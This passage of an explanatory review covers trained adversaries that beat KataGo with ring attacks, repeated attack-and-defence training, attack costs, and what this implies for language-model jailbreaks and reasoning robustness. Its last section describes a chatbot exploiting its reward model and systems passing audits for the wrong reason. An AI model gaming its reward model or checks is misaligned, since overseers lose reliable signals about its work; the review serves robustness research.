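For the big attack, he aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups many liberties. He also let KataGo's ring form an eye, because this had helped some earlier attacks. He won on his third try, against eight times as much search as in the continuous game. The researchers think people could use the attack against still deeper search.

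The big adversary had trained against the May 2024 network, but Pelrine played the December 2023 one. His results therefore compare how difficult the attacks are on the same network. They don't show whether a person could beat the later network as easily.

### What the patch achieved

The new training made KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 97% of its games against the unrepaired 2022 network at 4,096 visits and 82% at a million. None of the new ring adversaries won more than 75% at 4,096 visits, and the best result at 65,536 was 56%. Their total training also took more compute than the original adversary's 2,223 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the repair complicated the attacks and may have narrowed their range.

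However, attacking did not take more compute relative to KataGo's own training. The original adversary used about 10% as much compute as its victim, and the big adversary used 9%. Attackers could also build each new attack from the last one, while defenders had to wait for somebody to show them the next weakness.

Extra search did not reliably protect the repaired KataGo either. By the Elo formula used earlier, the big adversary's 75% win rate at 4,096 visits is a lead of 191 points, and its 56% at 65,536 visits is a lead of 42. KataGo therefore gained about 150 points by searching 16 times as much, or 37 for each doubling. Against the continuous adversary, it gained about 280 points, or 70 for each doubling. KataGo's training site estimates that doubling a network's speed adds around 150 to 250 points in games between its own networks. Those games use only hundreds of playouts a move, and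 each doubling probably adds less in deeper searches, but the gains against the adversaries are still much smaller.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on rings. The networks of December 2023 and May 2024 also used a newer convolutional design and had trained for longer overall, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes. Adversaries that trained for longer might also have won more often.

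Wu gives a convincing reason why examples alone have not solved the problem. Rings vary in many ways that affect the correct move, and he lists some of them in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*:

- the size of the ring, and how solidly its stones connect;
- whether it has a large eye, a small eye or none, and whether the eye is of the two-headed-dragon type;
- whether the group inside is alive, dead or undecided;
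- whether the ring must win a race for liberties, make its own eyes or do both;
- how many liberties each group has, and whether some of them depend on a ko or on preparatory moves;
- whether there is another ring inside the first.

A rough count shows the difficulty. Splitting each item in the list into its parts gives ten features. If the eye's size, the state of the inner group and the ring's task have three options each, and the other seven features have two, there are $3^3 \times 2^7 = 3{,}456$ combinations. Some of these cannot occur, but many features have far more than two possible values.

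Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but the network does not seem to apply enough of what it has learned from them to rings. An adversary needs only one combination that KataGo misjudges. Once it finds one, further training does little to push it towards others, so the defenders see only a small part of the problem in its games.

Wu therefore advises against attaching much importance to the particular kind of ring an adversary uses. The continuous and big attacks are probably two of the many cases in which KataGo had not learned to evaluate rings correctly, rather than two separate defects that two sets of examples could remove.

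### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Training to correct KataGo's blind spots and other misjudgements continued after Tseng's experiments and throughout 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks. The page warns that FD3, a popular network that users fine-tuned privately in late 2024, might lack the latest corrections, although it was at least about as strong as the official networks in normal games. People who choose a network for its strength may therefore be using one with weaknesses that official training has since reduced.

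According to the same page, Go networks in general are weak in positions with very large groups and capturing races. The weakness is probably worse in a small six-block network released in 2025, because it has too few layers to cover the whole board.

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large ring and other features will still defeat the network. He contrasted this with people, who can often understand the idea after a few examples.

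Go Magic adapted the article from a podcast and does not date the conversation. The host says the attack research came out a year or two earlier, which suggests the conversation took place around 2024 or 2025. Wu's assessment may therefore describe KataGo's later convolutional networks and not the transformers it uses now.

KataGo's software has changed too, but its release notes from mid-2024 to *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) do not mention the problem with rings or describe a specific defence against it. Two changes have some bearing on the attacks. Since April 2025, KataGo's search has by default considered both passing and playing on when a pass would end the game, provided it uses enough visits. This should make the early-pass exploit harder still. An optional feature from October 2025 is for studying games. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo discovers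 a move it had missed, it can use that discovery when the user returns to an earlier position. KataGo would not get this help from an opponent in a live game.

According to KataGo's training site, the transformers now used in the official run are stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks, although a September 2026 update reported training problems that were probably still limiting them. The site's updates don't cover how the transformers handle rings, and its ratings don't measure this because they come from games between KataGo networks, which rarely produce positions with rings.

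There appears to be no published test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The most recent official network in Tseng's experiments dates from May 2024. The experiments did not include a larger 28-block network that KataGo released that month, which was much stronger for the same number of visits. The newer networks have had far more training on rings, and Ju's experiments suggest that transformer layers may also help. But Tseng's transformer looked fairly safe until an adversary was trained against it, so neither change is good evidence that today's KataGo would withstand a new attack.

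## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could train only on rings that an attacker or a player had already shown them. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to find the attacks first, using a method they call iterated adversarial training. They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, hoping the attacker would eventually find no new attacks.

Earlier work gave a reason to go beyond one round of attack and defence. Gleave and colleagues had retrained a simulated robot against an adversary whose training had finished, as Czempin and Gleave recall in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). The robot learned to resist that adversary, but it lost to a newly trained one and played worse against normal opponents.

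### The nine rounds

The defender started as the 2022 network and the attacker as the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two halves:

1. The defender continued training from its previous version. It played 18% of its games against the frozen attacker from the round before and the rest against itself. The researchers stopped when its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
2. The attacker continued from its own previous version, using victim-play against the new, frozen defender. The researchers stopped when it won most games at a chosen amount of search or had used up its compute budget.

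In self-play the defender learns from both sides' moves, but against the attacker it learns only from its own. The attacker's games therefore supplied about

$$\frac{0.18}{0.18 + 2 \times 0.82} \approx 10\%$$

of its new training positions. In preliminary tests, a share of 20% or more often made the program much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the attacker.

KataGo's own patch starts only a small share of self-play games from positions with rings. In the repeated rounds, the defender played whole games against an attacker, and far more of them. Learning to handle the weakness this way takes more games, but nobody has to understand the weakness or write positions by hand.

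### What the defenders learned

With 256 visits a move, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, but it rarely reached 100%, although the attackers are otherwise very weak players. With 16 visits the defenders still lost a significant share of games, and with 4 they remained easy to beat. During the last round, the defender's win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%, while at 300 visits it stayed near 97%. The defenders evidently still relied on search to catch dangers that their networks missed.

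The attackers could generally beat all the previous defenders. Each defender could also beat all the previous attackers, probably because its pool of training positions was large enough to hold the games from every round. The two sides were therefore not just cycling through the same few strategies, since an old attack would then have worked again on a later defender.

The nine defenders also played the continuous adversary, which none of them had faced before. Their results against it improved until the fourth round and then levelled off, so the last five rounds added little protection against this attack.

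The ninth attacker, which trained against the final defender, won 59% of their games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. In training, the attacker had never faced more than 512 visits. By the Elo formula used earlier, the defender gained about 120 points from searching 16 times as much, or 30 for each doubling. That is slightly less than the official May 2024 network gained against the big adversary.

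The ninth attacker also won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, without having trained against it. That network had learned from a year of hand-picked ring positions, while the final defender had learned from nine rounds of attacks. Since the same attacker could beat both, the two kinds of training had left some of the same weaknesses.

### Attackers that had not seen the earlier rounds

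The ninth attacker had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because its predecessors had trained against every version of the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers against the final defender alone. The "atari" attacker started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on rings, and the "stalling" attacker started from the final version of that adversary.

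| Attacker | Total GPU-days | Share of final defender's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 7,337 | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stalling | 2,434 | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The atari attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari and gets the defender to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-point gap. It is normally strong because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other and stay connected. The attacker surrounds the ring, then threatens to split a joint. The defender connects, which leaves the ring with one liberty, and the attacker captures the ring. The defender could have saved it by capturing one of the stones in atari instead of connecting.

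The stalling attacker passes on its first few moves, for unclear reasons. When it plays Black, the defender could answer the first pass with its own and win by komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the attack in these games. The researchers expect that they would have found another ring attack if they had trained against the changed setting.

These attackers use 600 visits, slightly more than the defender's 512, but their wins don't depend on the extra search. The stalling attacker won as often with 64 visits as with 600, and the atari attacker won 13% of its games with no search at all.

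The failure of both new attackers at 4,096 visits is the best evidence that the nine rounds helped. The original adversary had gone on to beat the 2022 network at that depth, while the new attackers stopped improving. But the ninth attacker's results show that the final defender still has weaknesses at much greater depths. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved, so training the new attackers for longer might have changed the result.

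The attacker's starting point also seems to matter. When the researchers started an attacker as a copy of the 2022 network and trained it against that network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. An attack may therefore fail more because of where the attacker started than because the defender is strong.

### Rings with different interiors

All nine attackers won by capturing rings, but they didn't all set up the capture in the same way. The first put a small living group inside the ring and let the defender make an eye. The second built a very large inner group. In rounds four to six, the attacker claimed an area and let the defender break in. The defender's stones cut off a small group at the edge and formed a ring around it. The seventh and eighth attackers built ko fights into the inner group. The ninth used a small diamond of four stones.

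The rings also moved towards the centre of the board, along one axis in the third round and along the other in the fourth. This resembles the LessWrong commenter's prediction that a network would learn to avoid rings in one place and then lose to them in another. The rings' shapes changed at the same time, however, so the defenders may have been responding to something other than location.

A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, despite their differences. The defenders had to learn each variation from new games, so they apparently never learned the general rule.

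The repeated appearance of rings is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the nine attackers started from one that already used rings, and adjusting an existing trick is easier than learning a new one. The atari attacker, which also came to use rings, is a better test because its starting version did not depend on them. But that version had already developed into a ring attacker once, in the original training run. The gift adversary started from the same version and found a different weakness, so rings are not the only possible outcome.

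### Ordinary strength and human opponents

The defence made the program weaker at normal Go. When both use 4,096 visits, the 2022 network beats the final defender in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues estimate the defender's rating at 5,017, which is 107 points below the 2022 network but still far above any human. Some of this loss may instead come from the researchers switching off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify their work.

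Tseng and colleagues report no human game against the final defender from the nine rounds. The transformer was the easiest of the defended programs that Kellin Pelrine beat by hand. He used an inner group like those in some of the original adversary's wins and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that the program had to detect the danger early.

His hardest win was against KataGo with 512 visits, using the continuous attack. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits in the decisive position, it made the same mistake. A person might therefore be able to beat deeper search too, though probably only after many attempts.

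### The balance of costs

Finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them.

| Round | Defender's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Most visits the attacker faced in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
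| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The average defence took 31 GPU-days, or about 0.1% of the compute used to train the 2022 network. KataGo's official patches were similarly effective against known attacks. After David Wu added positions from games played by the gift and continuous adversaries, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the continuous adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits.

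Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers, although these figures seem to favour the defender. Both views are reasonable. A developer who can wait for each attack and then respond needs little computing, but one who wants to be safe before release must also find the attacks, and so needs the computing in both columns of the table. Including the original adversary, the nine defences took about 6,600 GPU-days on top of the computing used for the 2022 network. The stalling attacker, which started from the original adversary, needed only 211 more GPU-days to win 91% of its games at 512 visits.

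The ratio of 18 to 1 also depends on choices the researchers made. In the fourth round, they used about 420 GPU-days to train the attacker against an intermediate version of the defender, and later thought this training had been unnecessary. In several later rounds, they stopped training the attacker before it could beat a defender that did a lot of search.

Stopping early saved compute but made some defenders look stronger than they were. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more. The ninth attacker later beat all three defenders, even at 4,096 visits.

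### Cheaper and more varied attacks

One remedy is to train against many more attacks. At the average compute used per attack in these experiments, producing a thousand attacks would take about 568,000 GPU-days, or 26 times the training compute of the 2022 network. Training the defender to stop them would take about 31,000 GPU-days. This remedy would work only if attacks took much less compute or the defender learned more from each one.

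MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for situations that a program handles badly, without training an attacker. Its quality-diversity search collects many different failures instead of looking only for the worst one. In Go, such a search might supply starting positions for KataGo's patch, whether or not an opponent could reach them in a real game. No one appears to have published an attempt to do this.

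Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues also suggest, looks for failures inside the network. Let $h$ be its early layers, $g$ the remaining layers, $s$ a position and $y$ the correct answer. Training then seeks weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(s) + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $L$ measures the error and $\delta$ is a small change to the network's internal activations. The trainer calculates the change that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights so that the network still answers correctly. This is far quicker than finding a sequence of legal moves that leads to the same error.

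The method may not help with rings, though, because it teaches a network to ignore small internal disturbances, and closing a ring is a real change on the board that the network has to take into account. The training also needs correct answers, and self-play can supply wrong ones when both sides misjudge a ring. Nobody appears to have tested the method in Go since it was suggested.

### Populations of opponents

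A program might have fewer gaps if it trained against many different opponents instead of only itself. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two simple games, training a program against a group of opponents that learned alongside it. In Laser Tag, where two players try to tag each other with a light beam, attackers needed more training on average to beat programs that had faced 20 to 80 opponents than to beat one trained by self-play. In the other game, Simple Push, using more than two opponents gave no significant further benefit. Training with $n$ opponents takes $n + 1$ times as much compute, or 81 times as much for 80 opponents.

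Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the opponents more systematically. The method keeps a pool of strategies and plays them against one another. It then calculates an equilibrium mix $\sigma_t$ of the strategies in the pool and trains a new one to beat that mix:

$$\pi_{t+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi' \sim \sigma_t}\big[u(\pi, \pi')\big]$$

The new strategy joins the pool, and the process repeats. If every new strategy were an exact best response, the mix's exploitability would eventually fall to zero. This procedure should find strategies like the ring attack, since it is a good response to KataGo. But each step is a complete training run, and the attacks in the nine rounds took 568 GPU-days on average.

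Tests of PSRO in smaller games are discouraging. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) calculated exact exploitability in five games with hidden information, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. Over 7,000 training runs, PSRO did poorly in most of the games and never outperformed well-tuned self-play with standard learning methods. The study tested only the original version of PSRO and stopped each run after 10 million steps, so later versions or longer training might do better.

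*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result from six two-player video games. In most of the games, newly trained opponents exploited programs trained by self-play or PSRO. A method called Nash-DQN did better. Neither work tested Go, and there appears to be no published test of PSRO against ring attacks.

### DeepNash and its successors

DeepMind built DeepNash to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces. Ordinary self-play in Stratego can cycle through strategies that each beat the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's training penalises departures from a reference strategy so that learning converges. The resulting strategy becomes the next reference, and repeating the process approaches an equilibrium. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash reached third place among the human players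 on the Gravon platform.

Tseng and colleagues point out that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go should not rule this approach out. But in tests by Rudolph and colleagues, DeepNash's algorithm usually did worse than the standard methods and never did better.

A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, gives stronger evidence for regularised self-play, the broader approach of penalising large departures from a reference strategy. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, and it cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, winning 15 games, drawing four and losing one. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned extra money for each win or draw.

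This was a serious test against a human, but KataGo would also have passed most such tests before researchers trained an attacker against it. Trained attackers can still exploit programs that learn by regularised self-play. *NashDreamer* (2026) measured the exploitability of one such method in a small version of Battleship. The average estimate fell from 1.20 to 0.83 as the program trained, still well above zero.

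The approach may also address the wrong problem, because it mainly prevents the cycling between strategies that hidden information causes, and Go has no hidden information. KataGo's trouble with rings seems to come from a misjudgement that both sides share and rarely test. A penalty that keeps play varied might produce more rings, but neither side would necessarily learn to attack them.

*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied a regularised method to Go and tested it against two older programs, GnuGo and Pachi. These matches measured ordinary strength, not resistance to a trained attacker. They also used 9×9 boards, where none of the known ring attacks has worked.

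### Defenders that keep learning

In all these experiments, the program stayed fixed while the attacker learned to beat it. Tseng and colleagues suggest removing that advantage by updating the program while attackers are still learning. A related approach, stateful detection, records users' requests and looks for patterns that suggest someone is developing an attack.

If a program runs only on its owner's servers, the owner could plausibly defend it by noticing attacks and learning from them, because known attacks are easy to stop. The original cyclic adversary needed about a million training games, which the owner could notice. This defence would help KataGo much less, because anyone can download a network and train against a private copy. An attacker could also practise on a public program and then use the same attack on a private one.

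Continual learning can also introduce new faults, which is why developers freeze their programs. An attacker might lose some games on purpose to teach the program a bad habit. The nine rounds did not test continual learning as a defence, because each side waited for the other to finish training.

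## Judging what the result implies for other capable AI systems

Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in automated trading or self-driving cars. They didn't test such systems, so the warning depends on how far the Go results generalise. People have also used the results to argue that Go programs are not really superhuman, that an AI system trained to satisfy another AI system will learn to fool it, and that trained attackers are a good way to find hidden flaws.

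### Skill and reliability

Researchers had known for almost a decade that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier fail, but many hoped that such mistakes would disappear as AI systems became more capable. Adam Gleave recalled that when he started the Go project, about half of the people who offered an opinion thought he was very unlikely to find a serious flaw in a superhuman program, while the other half thought the existence of such flaws was too obvious to be worth demonstrating. Gleave expected flaws but did not know how hard they would be to find. He concluded from the results that robustness improves less with scale than he had believed.

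KataGo's losses are a clear counterexample to the claim that high average skill always brings reliability, but they cannot show how often skilled systems have such flaws. To support a broader conclusion, Tseng and colleagues argue that Go was a favourable case for robustness, because it has few legal moves and the program's whole purpose is to beat its opponent. If robustness cannot be achieved even there, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings.

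But Go also favours the attacker in some ways. The cyclic adversary could play a million practice games at no risk, against an opponent that never changed, and each game ended in a clear win or loss. It had a hundred or more moves to set up one mistake that decided the game. Someone attacking a bank's trading system would get fewer attempts and less clear feedback, and the bank might notice. That attacker could, though, choose from a far wider range of inputs than the moves on a Go board.

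Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest attacking strong programs in other games. FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) proposes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, as a target. The essay predicts that chess programs will be harder to exploit, because search with hand-written rules is enough for superhuman chess. A successful attack would be good evidence that the problem is not unique to Go. Timbers and colleagues had beaten only an early version of their own chess program.

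Image classifiers support the general claim better than chess does. According to the essay, one of the best defended classifiers of 2022 could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of test images if an attacker made only a tiny change. For a change three times as large, still invisible to people, the figure fell to 54.6%. The best undefended classifier scored 91.0% on unaltered images, and a classifier from 2012 scored 62%. On this measure, reliability had improved much less than accuracy over ten years.

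The essay also considers a more hopeful explanation, that current systems are vulnerable because they are less competent than their average results suggest. For example, KataGo struggles in positions that need careful counting. Systems that really understood their tasks might not have such flaws. FAR AI's researchers found this plausible but were deeply uncertain. They called for scaling laws for robustness, which measure how quickly robustness improves as systems grow. Comparing that rate with the rate at which ability improves would show whether the gap between the two will widen or eventually close.

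### Concepts that match only in ordinary cases

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a different reason for surprise. Go has few concepts, and liberties and living groups are among the most basic, so the author had been certain that programs as strong as AlphaGo must have learned them properly.

This bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any good learner will arrive at them. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter called KataGo strong evidence against it, because KataGo had apparently learned something that matches the real concept of liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for an opponent to exploit. David Wu replied that the correct liberty count and the faulty one he had proposed fit ordinary games almost equally well, so a slight difference in how easy each is to learn could determine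 which one a network learns.

Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, that the attack was a further case of natural abstraction. The essay's author suggested that this may be because people can describe the adversary's trick in terms of live groups and capturing races, whereas it could have won through a series of slightly odd moves that no human would recognise as a strategy.

Whichever side is right about the hypothesis, the episode exposes a limit of ordinary testing. Suppose that a learned concept differs from the correct one in a share $\varepsilon$ of normal games. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen test games contain no such case is

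$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

David Wu's upper estimate is that 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not clearly safe. Even at that rate, there is a 37% chance that a thousand games contain none. An attacker who can create a rare case like this on purpose does not have to wait for it to occur.

### Evidence from language models

Both Go papers contrast KataGo with language models, which they describe as still struggling to match or surpass people. That description is out of date, because as of late 2026 the best language models outperform human specialists at some tasks in mathematics and programming. The same question can now be tested in a much broader kind of system.

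*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how robustness changes as both the model and the attacker get more computing. The models performed classification tasks, such as recognising spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, but more computing for the same improvement.

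The study then compared the attacker's computing with the defender's. A simple way to write the relationship is

$$\log C_{\text{attack}} = a + b \log C_{\text{defence}}$$

where $C_{\text{defence}}$ is the computing spent on adversarial training and $C_{\text{attack}}$ is what an attacker then needs to succeed at a given rate. If $b$ were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. In the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so attackers had the advantage throughout. But larger models with more adversarial training also shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. If that continues, defence could eventually become the easier side.

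Wang and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in Go. They needed more computing to raise the adversary's win rate by a given amount against a KataGo network that had trained on rings than against one that had not. They thought it plausible that, with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

Several teams have also tested whether longer reasoning makes language models safer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Like KataGo's search, this uses extra computing to check an initial guess. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without adversarial training for the tasks. The models became more robust across a variety of attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero,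 though there were important exceptions.

This is a better result than KataGo achieved with ten million visits a move. It is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the Go results, that extra computation at run time can never make up for a flawed network. But the Go experiments suggest some caution, because programs that looked safe against an existing attack often lost to a newly trained attacker. A low attack success rate is therefore most convincing when the attacker could adapt to the model at its full reasoning length.

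Later experiments found that under some conditions reasoning helps less, or even does harm. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed the benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when they let the attacker see the intermediate steps, models became less robust the longer they reasoned. This can happen because each extra step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If that chance is 0.1% per step, a chain of 100 steps reveals it about 10% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about 63%. Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses outside tools while reasoning gives them other ways to attack.

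*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. On this hypothesis, a model that has had adversarial training can still identify the input's contents and apply its safety instructions, while a less robust model starts from a distorted representation that more reasoning does not correct. Models that are already robust would therefore gain the most. Consistent with this, weaker models also began to benefit when the researchers limited how much an attacker could change the input.

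The first part of this explanation fits KataGo well. Its search relies on the network's judgement of each position, so searching more helps little when the network repeatedly misjudges a ring. The prediction that robust systems gain more is harder to see in Go. For each doubling of search, the unrepaired 2022 network gained about 41 Elo points against its attacker, while the repaired versions gained 30 to 70. These figures come from games against different attackers, so the comparison is only rough.

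The language-model evidence supports a weaker claim than the one people often draw from Go. Making a model larger does not reliably make it robust on its own, but adversarial training and hidden reasoning can make it much more robust. The reasoning experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which are far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a reprint of a July 2024 news article, Gleave was more pessimistic. If researchers could not fix the problem in a domain as simple as Go, he saw little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that make chatbots give out harmful information. The comparison leaves out some defences that KataGo lacks. A chatbot can refuse a suspicious request and its owner can close an attacker's account, whereas KataGo must make a move in every position.

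### Could someone exploit a person in the same way?

The comparison between KataGo and human players may be unfair, since nobody has attacked a human as thoroughly. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times. The commenter doubted that someone who won with a trick found by training against the simulation would really have beaten Carlsen.

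The essay's author agreed that such an attacker would find flaws and win consistently, but expected that only a very strong grandmaster could exploit them. KataGo's flaw is different because the adversary that exploits it plays like a novice. The author made an exception for a bizarre trick, such as an opening so strange that Carlsen had a stroke and began to move at random, but winning that way would not count as beating him at chess.

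In its essay, FAR AI also doubts that people are robust. Some cult members have given up their possessions, freedom and even their lives, although humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them. People may have many more such weaknesses that researchers have not found, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can run a copy of a brain. Nate Morse, a Go teacher, made a similar point to Lantz in August 2026. He said that anyone who searched for the mistakes of Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, would of course find some, and that KataGo is just another very good player.

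Memory gives human players part of their protection. A player who loses a large ring of stones will be careful next time, while a frozen network makes the same mistake again. A human whose memory was reset after every game would lose that advantage, and might well have other weaknesses, perhaps ones that no computer shares. But memory does not explain KataGo's failure with rings. Amateurs can defend against the ring attack without having lost to it first, and KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack even after its developers had trained it on many examples. A reset human would therefore probably not share this weakness.

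### The meaning of "superhuman"

Some of the argument about whether Go programs are superhuman is only about words. The essay's original title described Go as no longer "solved", and the author used that word to mean that programs reliably beat people. Readers objected that Go had never been solved in the game-theory sense, which requires knowing the result of perfect play, and the author changed the title.

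The researchers adjusted their language too. Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu described strong Go programs as superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. The two kinds of strength are easy to separate with the notation used earlier for exploitability. If $u(\pi, \pi_v)$ is an opponent's average result against a player $\pi_v$, then that player's average-case and worst-case results are

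$$A = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim H}\big[u(\pi, \pi_v)\big], \qquad W = -\max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\pi, \pi_v)$$

where $H$ stands for human opponents playing normally and $\Pi$ is the set of opponents that count for the worst case.

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ includes every possible opponent, the best human does no better than KataGo. At 512 playouts, KataGo's estimated lead over the top human is 655 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 98% of games, so the human's $W$ is about −0.96 or lower. The cyclic adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games, so KataGo's $W$ is about −0.94 or lower. By this standard, every known player is terrible in the worst case. David Wu's distinction makes sense only with a narrower $\Pi$, such as opponents that an amateur can beat. KataGo's $W$ is then still about −0.94, while a strong human's is presumably close to +1.

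There is little real disagreement about KataGo's average-case strength. Morse called it "100% superhuman" even after Shin won their match in July 2026, because Shin had needed a two-stone handicap. Shin had every reason to play his best, since the prizes included 250 million won and a car, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). He began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo gained only about seven points on him. Morse considered that astonishing but did not believe Shin could play KataGo evenly without a handicap. KataGo also played below full strength. The rules stopped it from calculating during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报, and Morse thought its special settings for handicap games were probably off.

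In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long opening that fills much of the board, so that KataGo had less room to catch up. Morse explained that KataGo treats the opening as a difficult fight and cannot account for a professional having memorised the answers. Shin exploited what he knew about his opponent, but he also played excellent Go and did not use the ring attack. His win is therefore evidence about the size of KataGo's average lead and provides almost no evidence about its worst case.

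It is still unclear how vulnerable KataGo is now. Morse told Lantz that the ring trick would no longer work because the developers had patched its most obvious forms. He also believed that many other exploitable patterns exist, most of them harder for people to understand. He gave no test results, and David Wu thought that some unusual rings would still defeat the network. Morse is probably right that a player who copies the original trick would fail, but an attacker trained against the current network might still succeed.

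### Systems that learn from an AI judge

FAR AI worries most about AI systems that help train other AI systems. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they would prefer. Rating every answer by hand would take too long, so the reward model scores most of them, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores.

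*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls the chatbot the main system and the reward model used to train it a helper. If every current network is exploitable, so is the reward model. Training then searches for whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. In an invented example, the best honest answers score 8, but one answer in 10,000 is nonsense that the reward model wrongly scores at 10. A random check would almost never find the nonsense, but training that pushes hard enough for the highest score could end up producing little else.

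This happens in practice. The essay notes that reward models give high scores to some gibberish, so developers usually add a penalty. In symbols, training looks for a model $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and KL measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to familiar answers, where the reward model is more accurate, but also limits how much it can improve.

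In the essay, the researchers use their own judgement to rate several training methods by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how strongly training encourages it to do so.

| Method | The helper's role | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | scores the main system's work | medium | high | high |
| Scalable oversight | helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | medium | high | high |
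| Imitation learning | provides behaviour to copy | medium | low | low to medium |
| Imitative distillation and amplification | answers hard questions by consulting copies of itself, and the main system imitates the result | high | low | medium |
| Auditing tools | test or inspect the main system | low | medium | low to medium |

Auditing looks safer because the main system gets no reward for passing, but a developer who has spent a lot of money on a system is unlikely to scrap it after one failed check. If the developer adjusts the training and tests again, the system gets several chances to pass for the wrong reason.

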